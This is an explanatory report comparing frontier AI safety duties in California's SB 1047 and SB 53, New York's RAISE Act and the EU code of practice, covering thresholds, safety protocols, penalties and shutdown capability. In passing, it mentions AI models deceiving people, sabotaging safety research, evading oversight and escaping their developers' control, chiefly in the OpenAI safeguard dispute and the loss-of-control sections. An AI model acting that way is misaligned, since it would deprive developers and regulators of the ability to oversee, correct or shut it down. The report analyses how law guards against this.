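# Safety measures required of frontier AI developers in bills, laws and codes, 2023 to 2026

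## The bills, laws and codes compared, and the ways they require a safeguard

Frontier AI safety requirements are duties that a law, or a code linked to a law, places on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They concern rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking a power grid, or acting outside its developer's control. Legislators and code drafters listed much the same safeguards between 2023 and 2026. A developer should be able to shut its model down, and should protect it from theft, test it before release, let outsiders check the work, and report accidents.

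The texts differ in how firmly they require these safeguards. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to have certain safeguards in place before training began, but the governor vetoed it. The laws that California and New York later enacted mostly require the largest developers to publish a description of their own safeguards and follow it. The European Union wrote a long, detailed code that companies can choose whether to sign.

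### Frontier models, weights and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. That limit is hard to write into a statute because capability is difficult to measure and the limit keeps moving. Drafters therefore substitute the amount of computation that goes into training. They count it in arithmetic operations, and the usual American threshold is 10^26. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a "computing cluster" as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size would need about eleven and a half days at full theoretical speed to reach 10^26 operations.

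A compute threshold is useful because a developer can work out before training whether it will cross it, but the threshold can become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the EU code, includes a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. They wrote the chapter for some 5 to 15 providers and warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to raise it or to give providers a quick way to contest the presumption. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update its compute figure every year from 2027.

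Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters or train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

### The instruments

Voluntary measures came before the laws. In October 2023 the British government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which set out nine practices for developers, including model evaluations, security controls for weights, and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks, to state what level of risk they would not accept, and to hold a model back if they could not keep its risk below that level. No authority could enforce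 either document, but the American statutes later made publishing a safety framework their core requirement. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* opens with findings that describe such frameworks as existing industry practice and justify a law because some developers disclose too little or do so inconsistently.

California acted first, when its two chambers passed SB 1047 on 28 and 29 August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, objecting in part that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

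New York enacted its law in two stages. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature pass changes she and lawmakers had already agreed, known in New York as a chapter amendment, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The text she signed covered developers based on how much they had spent on computing power; Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, noted at the time that a test of $500 million in annual revenue would replace this. Hochul wrote in her signing memorandum that the original lacked "adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment, which repealed the 2025 article and replaced it with a new one, on 27 March 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act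 for Frontier AI Models* (2026), judges the result closer to California's law, with some marked differences.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Threshold | Law or voluntary | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (passed August 2024) | Developers of "covered models"; operators of large computing clusters | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost; for fine-tuned versions, at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million | Bill | Dead: the governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
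| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | Law | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 | Large developers | Spending on training compute | Law (signed December 2025) | The March 2026 amendment repealed and replaced it |
| RAISE Act, New York, as amended in March 2026 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | More than 10^26 operations; "large" means annual revenue above $500 million | Law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open |
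| EU general-purpose AI code, safety and security chapter (10 July 2025) | Providers that sign it | Models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Voluntary code; the AI Act behind it is law | In use; the Commission has had power to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 |

The amended RAISE Act uses compute to decide whether a company is a frontier developer, and revenue, including that of affiliates, to decide whether it is a large one. A small company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It does not have to write a safety protocol, which sets out how a developer manages severe risks, and it is not subject to the attorney general's penalties. The Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE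 Act* notes that the location of a company's headquarters does not determine whether the Act applies.

The American texts also put numbers on the outcomes they aim to prevent. SB 1047 defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The amended RAISE Act sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU chapter sets no such figure but requires every signatory to consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattack, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour, which has no counterpart in either American definition.

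New York has meanwhile prepared to enforce its Act. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026 under DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. A week later the attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds a requirement for independent audits. California may legislate further. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that the state's government issued recommendations for more safety legislation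 on 18 November.

Congress could still override the state AI laws, but it had not done so by the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement among the main attempts to override these laws, and none of them is a statute.

### The legal position of the EU code

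The AI Act is a regulation that binds every provider that places a general-purpose model on the European market. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It leaves the method largely open, and the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is meant to supply one. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* describes the code as a bridge until Europe adopts formal technical standards.

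Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). A provider that signs the code can use its adherence as evidence that it complies with the EU AI Act. The Commission promises in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, in return for this transparency, enforcement will focus on whether signatories keep to the code.

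A provider that does not sign the code has the same duties under the Act but must find its own way of showing that it meets them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must report its measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and explain why they are sufficient, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the measures in the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. A company that rejects the code may well end up comparing its measures with the code's anyway. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) adds that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The word "forcing" overstates the pressure, although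 refusing to sign does have disadvantages.

A signatory may also withdraw from the code at any time. It may opt out of one of the three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), but it then loses the benefit of the code for that part of the Act. The Commission said it would not necessarily treat incomplete implementation straight after signing as a broken commitment.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories as of September 2026. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The other eleven are ServiceNow, WRITER, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Pleias, Bria AI, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta,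 which declined to sign in 2025, is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers. The number has fallen from the roughly 26 early signatories that Kroet (2025) reported, and the list includes no explanation for the drop. The total is a poor measure of safety commitments, because the chapter on severe risks applies only to providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters expected there to be 5 to 15 such providers, including any that did not sign.

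The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before the duties applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about model security and external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The legal breach has to be a breach of the Act itself, and how heavily a missed commitment in the code will count against a signatory appears to be untested.

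### Five ways to require a safeguard

Most of these bills, laws and codes mix several forms of requirement, sometimes within one section. The form of a requirement determines what an authority must prove to show that a developer has not met it.

The plainest way to require a safeguard is the named measure, which the text itself specifies. Under SB 1047, a developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train a covered model. Full shutdown meant stopping the training and operation of every copy and derivative the developer controlled. Had the bill become law, California's attorney general would have needed to show only that the capability was missing when training started, not that the model was dangerous or that rival companies had such a switch. Lawyers could still have disputed the meaning of "promptly". The bill's main fines applied to violations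 that caused harm or threatened it imminently, so a missing switch on a harmless model would more likely have led to a court order than to a fine. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is equally definite, since the state has to establish when the developer knew enough and when it reported.

The EU code's security rules are more flexible, requiring either a listed safeguard or an equivalent. Appendix 4 of the chapter pairs each safeguard with an objective. Multi-factor authentication, for example, is listed under the objective of preventing unauthorised access to the network. Signatories that depart from a listed safeguard "will implement alternative security mitigations that achieve the respective mitigation objectives". The AI Office would therefore have to show both that the listed safeguard is absent and that the company's substitute fails to achieve the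 objective. The second is much harder to show because it depends on how the company's own systems work. In practice, the company would presumably have to explain its substitute first, and the dispute would be about that explanation.

For safeguards built into the model and its distribution, the same chapter offers only an illustrative list. Measure 5.1 requires mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough to withstand people who try to break them. It then lists eight, introduced by the phrase "Examples of safety mitigations are", ranging from filtering the training data to limiting access to vetted users. A signatory could omit any one of them without breaking its commitment. To establish a breach, the AI Office would have to show that the company's safeguards as a whole were inadequate for the risk. The best evidence would probably be testers getting round the safeguards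 and obtaining what the model was supposed to withhold.

Reasonable care is a general legal standard that gives a court even less guidance. It compares a developer's conduct with that of a careful developer, without specifying the steps to take. The California Legislature used it in SB 1047 as a catch-all beside the named measures, requiring developers to "take reasonable care to implement other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks of critical harm. The attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a careful developer would have done more. The bill listed considerations for that judgment, none of them conclusive. They included the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Because there are so few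 companies at the frontier, the most careful of them would have had some influence over the standard for the rest, and a lax industry would have made every company in it look better. In the amended RAISE Act, care remains only in the legislative findings, which express a hope that developers will take "due care". The operative sections impose no such duty, although the Act leaves obligations under other laws untouched.

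The New York State Legislature mainly requires large developers to describe their safeguards, and leaves the choice of safeguard to them. They must publish a safety protocol that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The attorney general can act on four grounds: the developer failed to publish or send a compliant document, made a materially false or misleading statement, failed to report an incident, or did not follow its own protocol. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. A violation is easy to prove when a company promised something specific and did not do it. If a company promised little and kept its word, the state would have to argue that the protocol did not describe its subjects "in detail", because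 showing that the safeguard itself was weak would not be enough.

The EU chapter, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act differ in how they treat a developer that keeps no register of the machines storing copies of its weights. Appendix 4 in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the EU chapter lists such a register, so a signatory without one would need another way to account for every copy. SB 1047 required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", and the missing register would have been one of many facts in judging whether a developer's protections were reasonable. Under the RAISE Act, a developer may go without a register unless its published protocol says that it keeps one.

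## The written safety protocol and the duty to follow it

All of these texts require a developer to write down how it manages severe risks and to follow what it has written. The document is called a "safety and security protocol" in SB 1047, a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, and a "Safety and Security Framework" in the EU code. The main difference is that SB 1047 and the EU code set a standard for how good the contents must be, while the current laws of California and New York do not.

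### The protocol in SB 1047

A developer would have needed a protocol before it started training a covered model. The California Legislature listed nine elements of the protocol in section 22603(a)(3). The first and most important required the protocol to specify protections and procedures that, if they worked as intended, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could therefore have broken the law by writing a protocol that was too weak, even if it followed that protocol fully.

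The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively, with enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had met them. A promise to "test models thoroughly," for example, would have been too vague for an outsider to check, unlike a promise to run four named tests on the final version of a model. The other elements included a testing procedure, the conditions for a full shutdown, and the process for changing the protocol. The testing procedure had to address later modifications to the model and the possibility that someone might use the model to build another dangerous one.

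The developer would have had to implement the protocol "as written", make senior staff responsible for compliance, and review the protocol every year against new capabilities and industry best practice. It would also have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full text. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance, including an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent critical harm.

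### The ten subjects in New York and California

In condensed form, the New York State Legislature's ten subjects for large developers in the amended RAISE Act are:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the protocol;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying mitigations based on those assessments;
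4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
6. updating the protocol, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report;
7. securing unreleased model weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance to make sure all this happens;
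10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two Acts, describes these requirements as copied from SB 53. The ten subjects do appear in the same order and the same words in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted law, apart from a hyphen and some cross-references. Only the sentence that introduces them differs. A Californian protocol "describes how" the developer "approaches" the subjects, while a New York one "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" them. A company that writes "we consider outside assessment case by case" has arguably described an approach, but it would struggle to call that a detailed account of how it handles outside assessment.

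California changed its wording late in the process. The July 2025 draft, as analyzed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", but only to write, implement and publish the protocol. The enacted law drops the phrase about detail and adds the words "comply with". New York adopted the duty to comply and restored some of the detail.

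New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, was stricter about substance than the amended version. According to Cooley, the protocol had to specify protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm, and the developer had to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The amendment replaced both requirements with subjects that the developer must describe. It kept a yearly review and the duty to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the document, both of which California also requires.

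### The protocol in the EU code

Signatories to the EU code commit to a "state-of-the-art" protocol. The code's glossary defines that term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, quotes this definition and shows what a developer might write.

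Measure 1.1 in the Future of Life Institute's edition sets out what the protocol must contain. The signatory gives a high-level description of how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, then adds more specific items. These must include trigger points, the moments in development when it will run quick checks on a model. METR suggests running these checks at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), after each stage of later training, and before giving more teams inside the company access.

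The signatory also has to define risk tiers, which are levels of capability that each require a set of safeguards. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. In METR's example, a model enters a cyberattack tier when it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking capabilities. METR warns that the safeguards in its example may not be sufficient for their tiers.

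For each risk with tiers, the signatory estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions. Neither American law requires a similar forecast. The forecast is useful because some safeguards take a long time to build. If a company expects to reach a tier in nine months and has barely started on the security required for that tier, the AI Office can raise the problem before the model exists.

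Measure 1.2 requires signatories to put the protocol into practice, with quick checks throughout a model's life and a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Under Measure 1.3, they must reassess the protocol every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that it no longer works. They assess whether the protocol suits the risks they face now and expect over the next year (adequacy) and whether they have followed it (adherence). They must list any departures, with reasons, and plan remedies where they might depart from it again.

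Under Measure 1.4, the signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the protocol or an update. It must confirm the protocol at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The public may see much less, since METR's example provides for publishing summaries only "as necessary". In California and New York, developers publish the protocol itself, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security.

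### A weak protocol, followed perfectly

Suppose a developer tests each new model with one multiple-choice biology quiz, leaves the release decision to the chief executive's judgment, and protects unreleased weights with passwords. Its protocol describes all of this openly and in detail and covers the ten subjects, and the developer does everything it promised.

This developer probably complies with SB 53. According to the California committee's analysis of the July draft, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and the enacted law added none. The attorney general could argue that a developer must actually do some of the things it has to describe, since a company with no capability thresholds cannot describe how it sets them. But the developer could meet that objection by setting a single threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it. New York's "in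 detail" requirement would make the developer write more about the quiz but not run a better test. The state's new AI office can make rules, including on "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to Cooley. Such rules would more naturally lead to fuller disclosure than to stronger safeguards.

The same protocol would have violated SB 1047, because a quiz and a password would not amount to reasonable care at a company building some of the world's most capable models. It would also have failed the requirement for objective terms, because it relied on the executive's unexplained judgment. Unless harm had occurred or was imminent, a court would probably have ordered the company to improve the protocol.

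An EU signatory with this protocol would fall short of several of its commitments. Some gaps would be obvious to anyone who read it, such as having no forecast or no tier beyond those the model has already reached. Whether the rest is "state-of-the-art" would be more open to argument, although a single quiz would be hard to defend when compared with other signatories' protocols.

### A strong protocol, broken

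A second developer promises ten demanding evaluations and a review by outside experts, then skips one evaluation to meet a launch date. Its model has still had far more testing than the quiz provided, but the developer has violated both SB 53 and the RAISE Act because it did not follow its own protocol. Cooley puts the maximum penalty in California at $1 million per violation. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. The original Act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

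The fines are small, but they give companies a reason to promise less, since doing so reduces their legal risk. Public embarrassment may discourage this, because customers and journalists can read and compare the protocols. SB 1047 would also have made the skipped evaluation a violation, but its minimum standard would have limited how much a developer could gain by promising less. In the EU, the skipped evaluation would breach the developer's commitment to implement its protocol, and the developer would have to record the lapse at its next reassessment.

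Even a diligent company can break a precise rule. Anthropic's public log of changes to its voluntary safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes a 2024 review of the company's compliance, which found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The company responded by extending the interval to six months. If a large developer missed a deadline in its statutory protocol by three days today, the delay would be a violation on a literal reading, though a state seems unlikely to sue over it. The same delay would not have broken a promise to evaluate "regularly".

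Vague drafting can also make it hard to tell whether a developer has departed from its protocol. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's protocol requires special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research when the model poses a high cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. SB 1047's requirement for objective terms was aimed at such disputes. SB 53 has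 no equivalent, so a developer can write an unclear promise and later choose the reading that suits it.

### False statements

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both ban frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. They also ban large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their safety protocols. A statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable.

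A developer that tests its model with a quiz can honestly publish a weak protocol. Its main legal risk is probably overstating its test results. If it advertises that its testing proves the model cannot help with biological weapons, the attorney general has grounds to sue.

SB 1047's ban was narrower, covering false or materially misleading statements about the protocol only where they also violated another provision of state law. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

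### Loosening a protocol

All of the texts let a developer change its protocol after publishing it. They differ in how much the developer may change and what it must disclose when it does.

| Instrument | What the developer must do after a change | Deadline | Limit on loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Publish a redacted copy of the new version and send it to the attorney general | 30 days | The new version must still satisfy reasonable care |
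| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Publish the new version and a justification | 30 days | The new version must still cover the ten subjects |
| EU code | Give the AI Office the new version, with a log of what changed and why | Five business days after confirming it | The new version must still be at least state-of-the-art |

Under the American deadlines for publishing material changes, a developer might loosen its protocol, release a model under the new terms the next day, and publish the change four weeks later. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not specify whether the old published version still binds the developer in the meantime.

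The best-known example of loosening came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document first published in 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the versions and find that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. It also moved protection of its model weights against state-level attackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals and a risk report every three to six months.

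Anthropic justifies the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by arguing that one developer cannot make the world safe by stopping alone. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Williams and Freund largely accept this argument and prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. They also point out that a footnote to the old pledge made an exception for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not commit to pausing.

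The revision probably had little effect on Anthropic's duties under SB 53, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is not the company's statutory protocol. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic had published a separate plan on 19 December 2025 for complying with the California law. Anthropic calls that document its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only what it is sure of meeting in the document that the state enforces. Even if the Responsible Scaling Policy had been the statutory protocol, Anthropic would have met the disclosure rule by publishing the new version with its reasons. The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in voluntary policies, but a sincere promise does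 not become false because the company later changes its mind.

Anthropic has less freedom under the EU code. As a signatory, it has committed under Measure 4.2 to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. That commitment still applies even though Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its own policy. However, Anthropic writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, which it has to justify to the AI Office.

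## The power to shut a model down

A developer that decides its model's risks are no longer acceptable needs a way to stop the model. This can be difficult because a popular model runs as many copies on rented machines in several data centres, and some customers may hold their own copies. Among the Californian, New York and EU texts, only SB 1047 would have required developers to have this ability. It would have placed a similar duty on companies that rent out very large computing clusters. California's governor vetoed the bill, so neither duty became law.

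### What had to stop

The California Legislature defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model that the developer controls, and the operation of all "covered model derivatives" that it controls. Derivatives included exact copies, copies with new tools or with their safeguards removed, copies combined with other software, and some copies that had been fine-tuned (trained further on extra data). A company that offered its model as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a research tool would have needed to be able to stop all three products.

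SB 1047's wording on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a mistake. A copy fine-tuned beyond the bill's compute and cost thresholds became a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if its fine-tuning stayed within the compute limit and cost more than $10 million. Most fine-tuning costs far less, so the definition, taken literally, could have let a developer leave many cheaply customised copies running. Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a supporter's commentary on the bill, instead treats every copy with less fine-tuning as a derivative, as one would expect. The June 2024 draft had no cost condition in this definition, so the legislature probably did not intend to exclude these copies when it added one.

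A full shutdown meant stopping the model, but the developer could have kept the weights and restarted the model later. The bill left each developer to specify in its safety protocol which circumstances called for a shutdown. No agency could have ordered a shutdown by itself, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

Shutting a model down can also cause harm. If a water company uses the model to control its pumps, a sudden stop might interrupt the supply. SB 1047 would therefore have required developers to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which it defined as systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. A developer might have warned the water company first, or cut off the general public before the utility. The clause gave no guidance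 on how to weigh a disrupted water supply against the danger from the model, and developers would still have needed the ability to shut everything down.

### How the definition changed in 2024

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The law firm Benesch said the version introduced in February required the capability for a full shutdown "of the covered model".

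The version of 5 June, reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), covered all copies and derivatives on any computer or storage device held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. A customer's private copy on a large commercial cloud would therefore have counted, even if the developer had no access to it. The draft exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated between the parties. This roughly describes an open-source licence, which lets anyone take the model on the same terms, though the exemption didn't use that term.

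Later in June, the committee replaced this definition with a list: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives controlled by a developer. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law, summarised this version of the bill and noted that people also called the requirement a "kill switch". The new list no longer extended to every copy on someone else's cluster, but it had two weaknesses. It began with "any of the following", so a developer could have argued that stopping one training run was a full shutdown. It also limited derivatives to those the developer controlled, but did not limit the model itself in the same way.

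By the end of August the legislature had corrected both problems by changing "any" to "all" and adding "controlled by a developer" to the entry for the model. A developer would then have had to be able to stop everything under its control, but nothing outside it.

### The open-source objection and the reply

Developers who publish a model's weights cannot shut down the copies that other people run. A duty to be able to shut down every copy would therefore have made it unlawful to publish the weights of a covered model.

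The Assembly committee described the requirement as a source of "constant consternation" among open-source developers and cited the California Chamber of Commerce's objections. The chamber argued that the requirement would discourage developers from releasing models openly, because they would have to build in shutdown capabilities and might be liable for later uses they could not control. It found the licence exception inadequate and hard to interpret, and wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead.

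In reply, the committee pointed to its new definition. A developer could put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs the model, rather than in the model itself, and did not need to be able to shut down derivatives outside its control. The committee wrote that people who downloaded open models could "rest easy" because those models would contain no permanent kill switch. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends a later version of the bill, says more explicitly that once a developer has released the weights, other people's copies are outside its control and the shutdown requirement does not apply to them. It also says that developers could choose their own method of shutdown.

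This reply deals with the fear of an impossible duty but does not settle the chamber's complaint about liability. A developer would still have had to take reasonable care before releasing the weights. According to Zvi, it would have remained responsible if its carelessness led to a critical harm through someone else's modified copy, unless that person had fine-tuned the model enough to become the developer of a new one. A court might even have expected more care before release because nobody can recall published weights.

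The exemption also leaves a problem, which Zvi acknowledges while defending the bill. If an openly released model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can shut down all its copies. The legislature could have prevented this only by restricting the release of the weights.

### The duties of computing providers

SB 1047 applied its rules for computing providers to anyone operating a "computing cluster". A cluster had to have a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which would take 100,000 chips each performing 10^15. Its machines also had to be suitable for training AI and "transitively connected" by data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, so that any machine could reach any other through a chain of such links. This definition left out small data centres and most university machines.

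The duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator needed written procedures for the following steps:

1. Record who the customer is, how to contact them, what business purpose they have, and how they pay, including details such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet.
2. Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model.
3. If the customer repeatedly uses that much computing power, check the information and repeat the assessment each time.
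4. Keep the internet addresses from which the customer gained access or administered the system, with dates and times.
5. Keep appropriate records of these steps for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request.
6. Have the capability to promptly shut down any resources that the customer is using to train or operate models.

Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules to make money laundering harder. The main benefit of SB 1047's rules would have been records that investigators could use. An operator that concluded a customer was training a covered model would not have had to refuse the business, notify the state, or check that the customer had a safety protocol. A customer could also have stayed below the threshold by dividing its work among several providers, though training across separate clusters is technically difficult. The bill did not specify the period over which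 an operator should add up a customer's use.

The operator's shutdown duty broadened over the summer. The Assembly committee's June summary mentions only resources used to train a covered model. By July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the duty extended to resources used to train or operate any customer's model, including models too small to be covered. Unlike developers, operators did not have to consider critical infrastructure when shutting down these resources or state in writing when they would do so, so a cloud company could have been able to disconnect a hospital's AI service without a plan for doing it safely.

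An operator that broke these rules could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Unlike the much larger fines for developers, these did not depend on harm, so a cloud company could have been fined immediately for lacking a shutdown capability.

### What became of the duties

SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act place their duties on AI developers, so the earlier customer checks and shutdown duty for cloud companies are gone. The ability to shut a model down has also become optional for developers, because it is not among the ten subjects that a protocol must cover under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act. The closest subjects are responding to critical safety incidents and managing the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. A developer can describe a way of responding to incidents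 that doesn't involve shutdown. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act was stricter about substance but also left this choice to developers.

The EU code treats losing the ability to shut a model down as a risk, but it does not require developers to have that ability. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the safety and security chapter, the phrase "shut down" appears only in the definition of loss of control, which includes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Every signatory has to examine that risk, develop scenarios for it, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. It lists withholding the model from the market, restricting it, withdrawing it and recalling it as possible responses when the risk is too high.

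No measure in the chapter requires a company to be able to shut a model down, and this ability is not among the examples of safety mitigations in Measure 5.1 or the security safeguards in Appendix 4. Measure 4.2 arguably implies it, since a company cannot withdraw a model from its own servers without a way to turn it off. The AI Office could also ask a company without this ability how it concluded that its risk of losing control was acceptable. But the office would have to show that this conclusion was unjustified, which California would not have needed to do under SB 1047.

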